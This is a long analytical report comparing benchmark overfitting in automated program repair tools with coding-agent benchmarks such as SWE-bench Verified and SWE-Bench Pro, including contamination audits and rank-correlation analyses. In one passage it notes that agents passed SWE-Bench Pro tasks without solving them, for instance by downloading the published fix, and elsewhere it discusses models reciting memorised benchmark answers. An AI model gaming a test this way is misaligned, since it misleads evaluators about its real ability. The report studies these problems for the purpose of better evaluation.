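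Aleti and Martinez cite a later manual review of more than 67,000 patches from the experiment. The reviewers judged about 900 of them correct, and these covered only 20 bugs: 14 of the 395 in Defects4J, 5 of the 40 in QuixBugs and 1 of the 1,158 in Bugs.jar. The relative gap between Defects4J and Bugs.jar is much larger for correct patches than for plausible ones. But the tools correctly fixed a larger share of the bugs in QuixBugs than in Defects4J.

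The review may have missed some correct patches. It reports none on IntroClassJava, but another group of researchers lists a handful there for jGenProg, RSRepair and Nopol. With so few correct patches, a few omissions could change the comparison between collections, though probably not the one between Defects4J and Bugs.jar.

That other group provides better evidence on correct patches. *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Recoder, a neural tool that learned from about 100,000 past fixes in GitHub projects. It compared Recoder with TBar and SimFix, the two best existing tools of its kind. TBar applies a set of repair patterns, while SimFix finds similar code in the same project and adapts it. Version 2.0 of Defects4J had recently added several hundred bugs, mostly from new projects, so the researchers could compare the tools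 on 395 older bugs and 420 newer ones. The table gives the number of correct patches out of all plausible patches.

| Tool | 395 older bugs | 420 newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| TBar | 42 of 81 | 8 of 50 |
| SimFix | 34 of 56 | 2 of 25 |
| Recoder | 51 of 94 | 19 of 46 |

All three tools fixed far fewer of the newer bugs, and a smaller share of their plausible patches were correct. That share fell from 52% to 16% for TBar, from 61% to 8% for SimFix and from 54% to 41% for Recoder. TBar's plausible patches dropped by less than half, but its correct patches dropped by four fifths. Comparing only plausible patches can therefore hide most of the decline, so the gaps in the 11-tool experiment may well understate the loss of real repair ability.

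The three tools rank in the same order on both sets of bugs when compared by correct patches. Counting plausible patches instead puts TBar ahead of Recoder on the newer bugs, 50 to 46, although Recoder correctly fixed more than twice as many of them.

The older and newer results are not fully comparable. The older results for TBar and SimFix came from earlier papers, while Zhu and colleagues adapted both tools and ran them on the newer bugs. SimFix had previously worked only on the version of Defects4J available at the time. People who know a tool less well than its developers may get worse results from it, and the teams may have judged correctness differently.

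Zhu and colleagues infer from the general decline that the newer bugs are probably harder to repair. This is plausible, but the decline is weak evidence for it, because the tools would also have declined if they were all suited to the older bugs. A separate measure of difficulty would be more convincing.

The results on one project, Closure, favour the idea that the newer bugs are harder. Closure supplied 133 of the older bugs and 43 of the newer ones. Recoder fixed 15 of the older Closure bugs, or 11%, and at that rate it should have fixed about five of the newer ones. Recoder and TBar fixed none of them, and SimFix fixed one. An unfamiliar project can't explain this, because both sets of bugs come from Closure. But the researchers evaluated their design choices on the older bugs, and those choices may have happened to suit those bugs in particular.

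The tools also declined unevenly, which greater difficulty doesn't explain. Recoder's success rate on the newer bugs was about a third of its rate on the older ones, while TBar's was less than a fifth and SimFix's about a twentieth. Zhu and colleagues attribute TBar's decline to its repair patterns, which its developers had validated on the older bugs. This is benchmark overfitting in the strict sense. They attribute SimFix's decline to the size of the newer projects, which are much smaller and so contain fewer pieces of similar code to copy. SimFix would have had that problem on these projects whichever benchmark its developers had used.

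Recoder did about as well on IntroClassJava as on the older Defects4J bugs, fixing 35 of 297 bugs (12%) compared with 13%. It did better on QuixBugs, where it fixed 17 of 40 bugs and all of its plausible patches were correct. Each QuixBugs bug involves a single line, which probably helps.

### RewardRepair on four sets of bugs

RewardRepair, another neural tool, was tested only on bugs that people had fixed with a change in one place, so one aspect of difficulty is roughly constant across its results. Its developers ran it both with and without giving it the location of the fault. The table shows how many bugs it fixed correctly.

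| Bugs | Tool must find the fault | Fault location given |
|---|---|---|
| 120 older Defects4J bugs | 29 (24%) | 45 (38%) |
| 257 newer Defects4J bugs | 24 (9%) | 45 (18%) |
| 490 bugs from Bugs.jar | 42 (9%) | 97 (20%) |
| 34 bugs from QuixBugs | 19 (56%) | 20 (59%) |

Even with this restriction, RewardRepair's success rate on the older Defects4J bugs was about twice its rate on the newer ones or on Bugs.jar. An increase in bugs that need changes in several places therefore does not fully explain Recoder's decline. Difficulty in finding the fault does not fully explain it either, since the gap remains when the tool is given the fault's location.

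The newer Defects4J bugs and the Bugs.jar bugs also give nearly the same rates, although different people collected them. The older Defects4J bugs, on which the field had built its reputation, give more favourable results than either of these two sets, which also come from real projects. That could be because the older bugs are easier, because researchers developed their methods on them, or because neural tools had seen some of their fixes in training.

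### What reviews of the benchmarks concluded

The 11-tool experiment changed what careful researchers reported. RewardRepair's developers, for example, cited benchmark overfitting as their reason for using several collections. But the field as a whole still relied on Defects4J. *Automated Program Repair: Emerging Trends Pose and Expose Problems for Benchmarks* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 118 papers published in five leading software engineering venues between 2018 and September 2023. Of these, 44 contained results on Defects4J. Only five contained results on ManyBugs, the C collection that grew out of GenProg's evaluation, and only two of those five included new results on it.

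Part of the reason is that Defects4J comes with what a researcher needs to build and test its programs, whereas some research groups could not get ManyBugs to run. The choice of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which bugs matter most to developers.

Results on the same benchmark were not necessarily comparable. Renzullo and colleagues describe how some researchers count a patch as correct if it passes the tests, while others require it to be equivalent to the developer's fix. Some tools have to find the fault, while others are given its exact location. A tool may also stop at the first plausible patch or keep searching until its time runs out. Any of these choices can change a score on the same bugs. The reviewers concluded that the field had concentrated on a few popular but increasingly outdated benchmarks, and that larger studies would not help until researchers dealt with the problems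 in how they evaluate tools.

Zhong and colleagues were more concerned about summarizing results as a single total. None of their nine tools was best on every type of bug. For instance, SequenceR fixed all 17 bugs caused by a wrong operator, but Recoder fixed more of those caused by a wrong variable. The tools could rank differently on a collection with a different mix of bugs. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting results by type of bug as well as the total.

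A fixed collection inherits its mix of bugs from the projects that supplied them, so researchers can't vary the difficulty or type of bug while keeping everything else the same. *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair* (Ebrahim, 2026) proposes generating bugs from a written specification, which would give researchers the control that the comparisons above lack. In a first trial, a language model produced 102 small Python tasks that passed automatic checks for the requested type of bug. The tasks may not resemble real bugs, though, and Ebrahim has yet to test whether their assigned difficulty matches how hard they are for repair tools to fix.

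### Level, rank and gain in program repair

The evidence shows most clearly that a tool's score on the older Defects4J bugs was a poor estimate of its score on other bugs from real projects, and usually much too high. This holds for plausible and correct patches, for tools of several designs, and in experiments by different research groups. Results on small programs are more mixed, and some tools did better there. Engineering, the choice of bugs and overfitting in the strict sense probably all contributed to the overestimates, but nobody has measured how much each one did.

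The tools' ranking on Defects4J carried over to some benchmarks but not others. For the 11 tools, the Spearman correlation between Defects4J and Bugs.jar is about 0.7, and between Defects4J and IntroClassJava about 0.6 (again this report's own calculation, from all attempts). Between Defects4J and Bears it is about -0.2, so the Defects4J ranking did not predict the ranking there. Technical problems distort the Bears figure. GenProg-A and RSRepair-A crashed on almost nine in ten of the Bears bugs, and Nopol went from first place on Defects4J to a single patch on Bears. On QuixBugs, no tool patched more than four bugs, too few to rank the tools meaningfully.

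The results for correct patches were also mixed. TBar, SimFix and Recoder ranked in the same order on the newer Defects4J bugs as on the older ones, but three tools are a small sample, and tools with closer scores could switch places, as Recoder and RewardRepair did. When the tools had to find the fault themselves, Recoder led RewardRepair by 39 correct patches to 29 on the older bugs with fixes in one place, but RewardRepair led by 24 to 19 on the newer ones.

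A tool's rank may also depend on more than its design. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Recoder fixed 66 of the older Defects4J bugs and SequenceR fixed 13 when both were given the fault location. When Zhong and colleagues trained both tools on the same data, SequenceR fixed 65 bugs in their test set and Recoder fixed 56. The reversal has several possible causes, because the two studies used different bugs and rules, but it gives some reason to doubt that Recoder's large published lead came only from its design.

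The evidence is thinnest on whether improvements carry over, because researchers seldom tested the same improvement on more than one collection of bugs. Zhu and colleagues removed four parts of Recoder one at a time, and correct fixes fell from 51 to between 23 and 35, depending on the part. They ran this test only on the older Defects4J bugs, so it is unknown whether those parts help as much elsewhere.

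RewardRepair is an exception. With the fault location given, adding a training stage that rewards patches for compiling and passing tests raised its number of correct fixes from 42 to 45 on the older Defects4J bugs, from 40 to 45 on the newer ones, from 93 to 97 on Bugs.jar and from 18 to 20 on QuixBugs. Each gain is too small to establish much on its own, but their shared direction suggests that an improvement can carry over to other benchmarks even when the success rate does not, at least when the change is general and not a pattern drawn from the benchmark's own bugs.

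## Three views on whether coding agents repeat the pattern

People who evaluate coding agents disagree about whether SWE-bench Verified scores mislead in the way Defects4J scores did. One group thinks they do, because models have seen the tasks and developers use the score to guide development. Another thinks scores mostly reflect one broad ability, so a result on one good benchmark helps predict results on the others. A third thinks agreement between benchmarks matters little as long as they all grade code by running tests, because passing tests is only part of a programmer's job.

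### Models that have seen the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

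The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It chose the 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

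The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced one particular implementation. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The grading tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer wrote but which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered behaviour outside the issue. One sympy fix addressed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the agent receives the text of only one.

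These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 found hard. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. If nobody can solve those tasks without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can't score much above 84%.

Some models did have information that the task descriptions didn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

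OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the developer's fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns, while another model rated how much the answers revealed. For at least some tasks, each of the three prompted models could reproduce the fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

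OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, and no longer reflect meaningful improvements in programming ability. The evidence shows only that models had seen some tasks and that this can help when the tests are faulty. OpenAI gave no count of the tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task anyway. Contamination also raises scores, whereas faulty tests lower them by rejecting good patches.

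Developers have reasons to let benchmark scores guide their work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic report SWE-bench Verified results alongside their other headline numbers when they release models. He also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model. This is evidence of a motive, but outsiders can't easily tell how much developers acted on it.

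### What became of SWE-Bench Pro

Several groups built new benchmarks because of these worries. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect new issues to limit contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has longer tasks, most of them with code that model developers were less likely to have used. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in several programming languages.

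Scale Labs' web page for *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination, a narrow range of tasks and oversimplified problems among the faults of earlier benchmarks. To reduce contamination, Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, took the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Another set of tasks comes from startups' private code.

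When SWE-Bench Pro launched in September 2025, the top models scored about 23% on its public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI presented the lower figure as a more accurate measure of ability. But the tasks were harder by design, which could have produced a large gap without any contamination. The company's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro: Raising the Bar for Agentic Coding* (2025), also reports that the same four models led on both benchmarks, which fits the idea of one broad ability at least as well.

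OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It had questioned models about both benchmarks and found fewer and milder cases of contamination with Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Five months later, it withdrew the recommendation. Its July 2026 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. By then, the best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

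For this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, put the number at 249. As on SWE-bench Verified, many of the tests required details that the task description left out. The engineers also judged that weak tests, which an incomplete fix could pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Repair researchers had found the same weakness in their own test suites.

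Developers had also begun to suspect memorisation on the new benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra quotes a note in OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5 saying that laboratories had seen evidence of it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Both companies still reported the scores.

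In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a corrected version of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The repaired and discarded tasks make up two thirds of the original set, far more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because they include 223 tasks in which the team changed only files that control the grading. The team also blocked several ways for agents to pass without solving the task, such as downloading the published fix.

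One of the repaired tasks concerns a program that lists installed applications. The instructions told agents to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system the researchers tried had solved the task. After they added a line about removing `.app`, all five systems they tested solved it.

Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the corrected tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems resolved 87.2%, so flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. The high scores may still reflect memorisation as well as skill. The new rules stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but the fixes are older than the models, which may have learned them in training.

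### One broad ability behind the scores

Google released Gemini 3 with a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks. Such tables are now common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why models tend to improve on many different benchmarks at once.

Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. A single sum captured about half of the variation. In this sum, the benchmarks all have positive and fairly similar weights. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 0.25 for the main part of FrontierMath, a math benchmark. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

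This is a good argument that coding agents are not simply repeating what happened with Defects4J. If SWE-bench Verified scores came mostly from memorised Django fixes, there would be little reason to expect them to rise along with science and mathematics scores. Program repair has no comparable evidence, because tools such as Nopol can't answer science questions.

The argument is stronger for models' ranks than for their absolute scores. If contamination added ten points to every model's score, the order of the models would stay the same, and so would the correlations. The analysis also lacks scores for many models on many of the benchmarks. Epoch AI filled in the missing scores with estimates based on similar cases, which may make the overall pattern look neater than it is.

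Epoch AI is cautious about what the pattern means. It describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability helps everywhere. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each.

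The difference matters for predicting how an agent will do on unfamiliar work, such as a company's large private codebase in an obscure language. In the deep world, a better model should do better on that codebase too, but in the contingent world it might not, unless its developer had also trained it on something similar.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that rank high on this measure are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefits apparently did not extend to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence, though still not conclusive, in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data. In presenting its Capabilities Index,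 which combines 39 benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise a model for specific benchmarks without making it better overall.

### Passing tests and doing the job

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied agents from 2024 and 2025 and found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR notes that better prompts might fix many of the problems, and that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would, so it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of satisfying reviewers. It accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but objects to reading a score of 60% as the share of real issues an agent could resolve.

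Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) go further in a position paper, *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*. They work at Tessl, which has built its own system for coordinating coding agents. They argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing in three ways.

One is that a single score mixes the model with its scaffold. They list nine entries from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%, a gap that might separate generations of models. The scaffold had less effect when Dan and colleagues ran three other models on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, each with the same three scaffolds. One model's scores varied by 0.9 points, another's by 1.7 and the third's by 7.5. Scores close to 100% leave less room for variation, and the teams on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard may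 have tuned their scaffolds to that benchmark.

In the position paper, Gorinova and colleagues also criticize SWE-bench's tests for depending on choices the developer made in the original fix, such as which functions exist and how other code calls them. They accept this when a task is so tightly specified that no other choice is reasonable. But developers also ask agents to design an interface or choose between architectures, and these tasks have several good answers. Tests also can't detect when an agent has duplicated existing code or ignored a project's conventions.

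Gorinova and colleagues' remaining complaint is that when an agent fails, a single score doesn't show which part to fix. They would like separate results for components such as the background information the agent receives. They agree that overall scores should stay, since users care about how the whole system performs. Programmers likewise test both the parts of a program and the whole.

They propose replacing tests based on one fix with checks that any good solution should pass, such as a property that must hold for every input. The main difficulty is specifying what the software should do precisely enough for automatic grading without dictating how to do it. Program repair researchers had much the same problem when their tests failed to capture what the programmer wanted.

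Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark for similar reasons. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term effects of a change. Open-source maintainers write the benchmark's criteria for judging whether a change is fit to merge.

Benchmarks that replace a simple test result with maintainers' criteria can still disagree with each other. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1, and all the models Cognition compared scored lower on it. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, but the model SWE-2 dropped from 50.0% to 23.9% and fell behind three models it had beaten on version 1.1. It is therefore still an open question whether a score on one such benchmark predicts a score on another.

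A benchmark that relies on tests can also be much stricter about what counts as success. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had models build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests on Replit, a platform for creating software with AI. Another agent then tested the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans. A build counted as a success only if it passed every plan for that product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but no more than 65% of their builds succeeded.

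Small failure rates would produce roughly this result. Each product has 32 plans on average, and if each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, only about 52% of builds would pass them all. The success rate on the stricter measure is also rising fast, from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family on the products that Catasta made public.

The three views overlap somewhat. Someone can believe that contamination has spoiled SWE-bench Verified and also that an uncontaminated version would measure too little. In an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, a member of OpenAI's evaluation team said they wanted future benchmarks to cover code quality, maintainability and open-ended design decisions.

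### How similar are repair tools and coding agents?

How much weight the program repair precedent deserves depends on how closely coding agents resemble repair tools. Repair researchers tuned search rules, such as TBar's repair patterns, which limit the changes a tool can make. Rules that suit one benchmark may therefore be of little use on another. The precedent is weaker for agents because they rely mainly on a general language model, which can write any change and which its developer also trains for many other purposes. An agent's scaffold is more like a repair tool, because a developer can adjust it while watching its score on one benchmark. Specialised training could also tie some of an agent's gains to one benchmark if the practice tasks closely resemble it.

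Another difference is that many repair tools could fit their patches to the grading tests. An agent on SWE-bench can't, because those tests are hidden, unless it memorized them in training. This makes program repair a weaker precedent for patch overfitting, though a wrong patch can still pass weak tests. Hidden tests can also reject a correct patch, which was less of a concern in program repair. When a repair tool's patch passed the tests, researchers could check whether it was correct. When an agent's correct patch fails a hidden test, the benchmark records a failure, and someone has to audit the task to discover the mistake.

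Prior exposure to benchmark problems makes the precedent stronger. Tools such as Nopol and TBar did not learn from large collections of code. Knowledge of Defects4J could reach them only through the people who designed and tuned them, so they had no prior exposure to a new collection of bugs. Neural repair tools, which learned from past fixes on GitHub, were an intermediate case. A language model may have been trained on the issue, the discussion, the fix and the release notes, even if nobody intended this. SWE-Bench Pro found that building another benchmark from old public code does not solve the problem.

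The number of published results is a reason to doubt that coding agents will repeat the pattern. Most repair tools had results on Defects4J and little else, so poor performance on other bugs could go unnoticed for years. AI companies publish results on many benchmarks at once, and a model tuned to only one of them would stand out. This weakens the precedent, but by less than the number of benchmarks suggests, because SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and the multilingual version all grade patches to GitHub projects by running tests and so can share the same faults.

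Companies also choose which results to publish, and some of the benchmarks are their own. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not disclose the tasks or give results for other companies' models. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check such a figure. A secret benchmark is less likely to end up in training data by accident, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it is good.

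An agent's score is therefore less likely than a repair tool's to depend on rules fitted to one benchmark, but more likely to depend on answers that were in its training data. Comparing agents with repair tools can't show how large the resulting error is, so settling the disagreement requires answering four factual questions.

1. **How closely do scores agree across coding benchmarks?** If one broad ability explains most of the results, agents should rank similarly on different benchmarks, even when the comparison includes only models of about the same age. If exposure explains much of them, the order should change on tasks the models cannot have seen.

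2. **Why do agents score lower on some other benchmarks?** They may have lost the advantage of familiar tasks, or the new tasks may simply be harder. Only lost familiarity would support the claim that agents repeat the pattern of benchmark overfitting.

3. **Does a gain on one benchmark carry over to another?** In Epoch AI's deep world it should, even to kinds of work that the developer ignored. In the contingent world, gains may appear together only because developers worked on each ability separately.

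4. **How many of the accepted patches are correct?** If wrong patches are equally common for every agent, scores are too high but the ranking is still useful. If some agents produce many more of them than others, several benchmarks could agree on a ranking and all be wrong about which agent fixes the most bugs.

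## How closely scores agree across coding benchmarks

The median rank correlation of 0.73, part of Epoch AI's case for one broad ability, comes from 15 benchmarks in its database. Epoch AI calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of benchmarks using the models they had in common, with at least five models per pair. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a difference that *Benchmark scores are well correlated* describes as modest.

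These figures are less useful for choosing between recent models. Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank models released years apart in the same order. Its results for METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Any sensible test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, and benchmarks with many such easy comparisons will correlate well with each other. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores could correlate less well with those of other benchmarks.

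Some of the correlations are also based on very few models. If two unrelated benchmarks shared only five models, their correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is less affected by chance, but the correlation for any single pair may not mean much.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI took the general agreement as grounds for its Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for ability. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

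```
predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))
```

Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best fit the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI then scales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

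Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 on that scale, with difficulties of 140 and 160. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (140) | Harder benchmark (160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |
| 180 | 98% | 88% |

Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. If the single-ability model were exactly right, all benchmarks would rank models the same way, apart from chance. Scores would still differ a great deal between benchmarks, but anyone who knew two benchmarks' difficulties and slopes could convert a score on one into a score on the other.

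The table also shows why a benchmark stops being useful once models do well on it. The two strongest models are 15 points apart on the harder benchmark but only 3 points apart on the easier one, where a few lucky answers could reverse their order. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses Epoch AI's index as a simple model, describes this as a design choice. Questions of similar difficulty distinguish well only between models whose ability is near that difficulty. A wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions for each comparison.

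Epoch AI accepts that a single number oversimplifies. The index is calculated from a set of benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that its median correlation with them is 0.90, but its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

Models also differ in ways the single number does not capture, and one of these is the second pattern in the scores, "Claudiness". Epoch AI compared the size of each pattern with what random data of the same shape would produce, and the result for Claudiness was borderline. The analysis therefore found a weak split between agentic tasks and the rest, but no separate coding ability, because SWE-bench Verified does not have a large weight in the pattern.

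A later comparison does show a difference in coding. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI recalculated each model's index using only software engineering benchmarks, then only mathematics benchmarks. It found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general index predicted. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

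### Objections to a single ability

Some critics argue that the common factor in benchmark scores is not an ability. It could instead reflect release date, because later models tend to score higher on every benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks and found that a single weighted sum of the scores captured 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark's scores, a single weighted sum still captured 77%. Improvement over time therefore inflates the agreement between benchmarks but doesn't fully explain it.

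Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to confirm a change. The only coding benchmark in either group is HumanEval, which asks for short, self-contained functions, so the result is only indirect evidence about coding agents.

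Model size is another possible explanation for the agreement. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns analyzed results from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the dominant factor in the scores apparently reflected how many parameters a model has. A statistical model that separated size from ability was better at predicting scores on tests left out of the analysis. If this holds for coding agents, almost any benchmark will correctly rank a small model against a huge one, but the ranking of two similar-sized models will be less certain. However, the tests were short language and reasoning tasks, and nobody has repeated the analysis on agents.

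Other critics accept that scores measure ability but think there are several kinds of ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four, for puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. SWE-Bench Pro is one of the three benchmarks that best define the number for agentic work. The four numbers predicted left-out scores much better than one number did.

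But the researchers had added human test-takers to the data. Most people do very well on visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite. No single scale could fit both groups, so some of the improvement probably comes from the humans and would disappear if only models were compared. The data also included only 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones.

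These objections mostly weaken the argument that SWE-bench Verified can be trusted because its scores rise along with science and mathematics scores. Scores in all three areas could rise because models are newer or larger, even if some of the coding scores came from memorization. Coding benchmarks might still agree with each other, and the best way to find out is to compare them directly.

### A worked example with ten models

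*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, lists the scores of ten models on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the SWE-bench format to nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks. The number in brackets is the model's rank.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
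|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 (1) | 76.2 (1) | 78.7 (1.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0 (2) | 73.3 (3) | 78.7 (1.5) |
| Hy3 | 78.0 (3) | 75.8 (2) | 63.3 (3) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 (4) | 61.1 (5) | 34.8 (8) |
| Nemotron Ultra | 70.7 (5) | 67.7 (4) | 53.9 (4) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 69.2 (6) | 60.3 (6) | 48.3 (5) |
| Nemotron Super | 60.5 (7) | 45.8 (7) | 38.6 (7) |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 57.6 (8) | 43.2 (8) | 23.6 (9) |
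| Gemma 4 26B | 52.0 (9) | 17.3 (10) | 39.0 (6) |
| Nemotron Nano | 38.8 (10) | 33.3 (9) | 6.7 (10) |

The two DeepSeek models tie on Terminal-Bench, so they share first and second place and each gets a rank of 1.5. The formula for the Spearman correlation is:

```
correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² - 1))
```

Here n is the number of models, 10, so the denominator is 10 × 99 = 990. Between Verified and Multilingual, six models move by one place and four keep the same rank. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 - 36/990, or 0.96.

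Between Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2 drops four places, which adds 16 to the sum, and Gemma rises three, which adds 9. Nemotron Ultra, Qwen and GLM each move one place and together add 3, and the tie adds 0.5. The total is 28.5, which gives 1 - 171/990, or 0.83. The formula assumes no ties, but correcting for this one still gives 0.83.

Nearly all of the disagreement with Terminal-Bench comes from Kimi K2 and Gemma. The other eight models are in the same order on both benchmarks, apart from the tie. Multilingual probably agrees more closely with Verified because both consist of GitHub issues graded by running tests. That similarity also makes the 0.96 weaker evidence of a broad ability than the 0.83.

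Part of Kimi K2's fall may come from how people ran it. Yu and colleagues used published scores where they could and ran the rest themselves, so scaffolds differ between models. Vals AI, an independent benchmarking company, used one simple scaffold for nearly all its results and measured Kimi K2 Thinking at 60.2% on Verified instead of 71.3%. With that score, the model would rank seventh on Verified, close to its eighth place on Terminal-Bench, and the correlation would rise to 0.92. Mixing scores from two evaluators is not entirely fair, but Vals AI's result for Nemotron Ultra, 69.0%, is within two points of the one in the table.

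### Where the level fails

The ranking of the ten models is much more consistent across benchmarks than their scores are. On average, a model scores about ten points lower on Multilingual than on Verified. Subtracting ten points from Gemma's 52.0% on Verified would predict about 42% on Multilingual, but it scored 17.3%. Hy3 scored only 2.2 points lower on Multilingual than on Verified. The drops from Verified to Terminal-Bench range from 0.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 36.5 for Kimi K2.

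Gemma and Qwen 3.5 35B are roughly similar in size, with 26 and 35 billion parameters, but they are 17 points apart on Verified and 43 points apart on Multilingual. One model's lead over another can therefore more than double on a benchmark of the same format. These results fit a general point that Gregory Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The order of scores on a test is more likely to hold for what the test is supposed to measure than the size of the differences between them.

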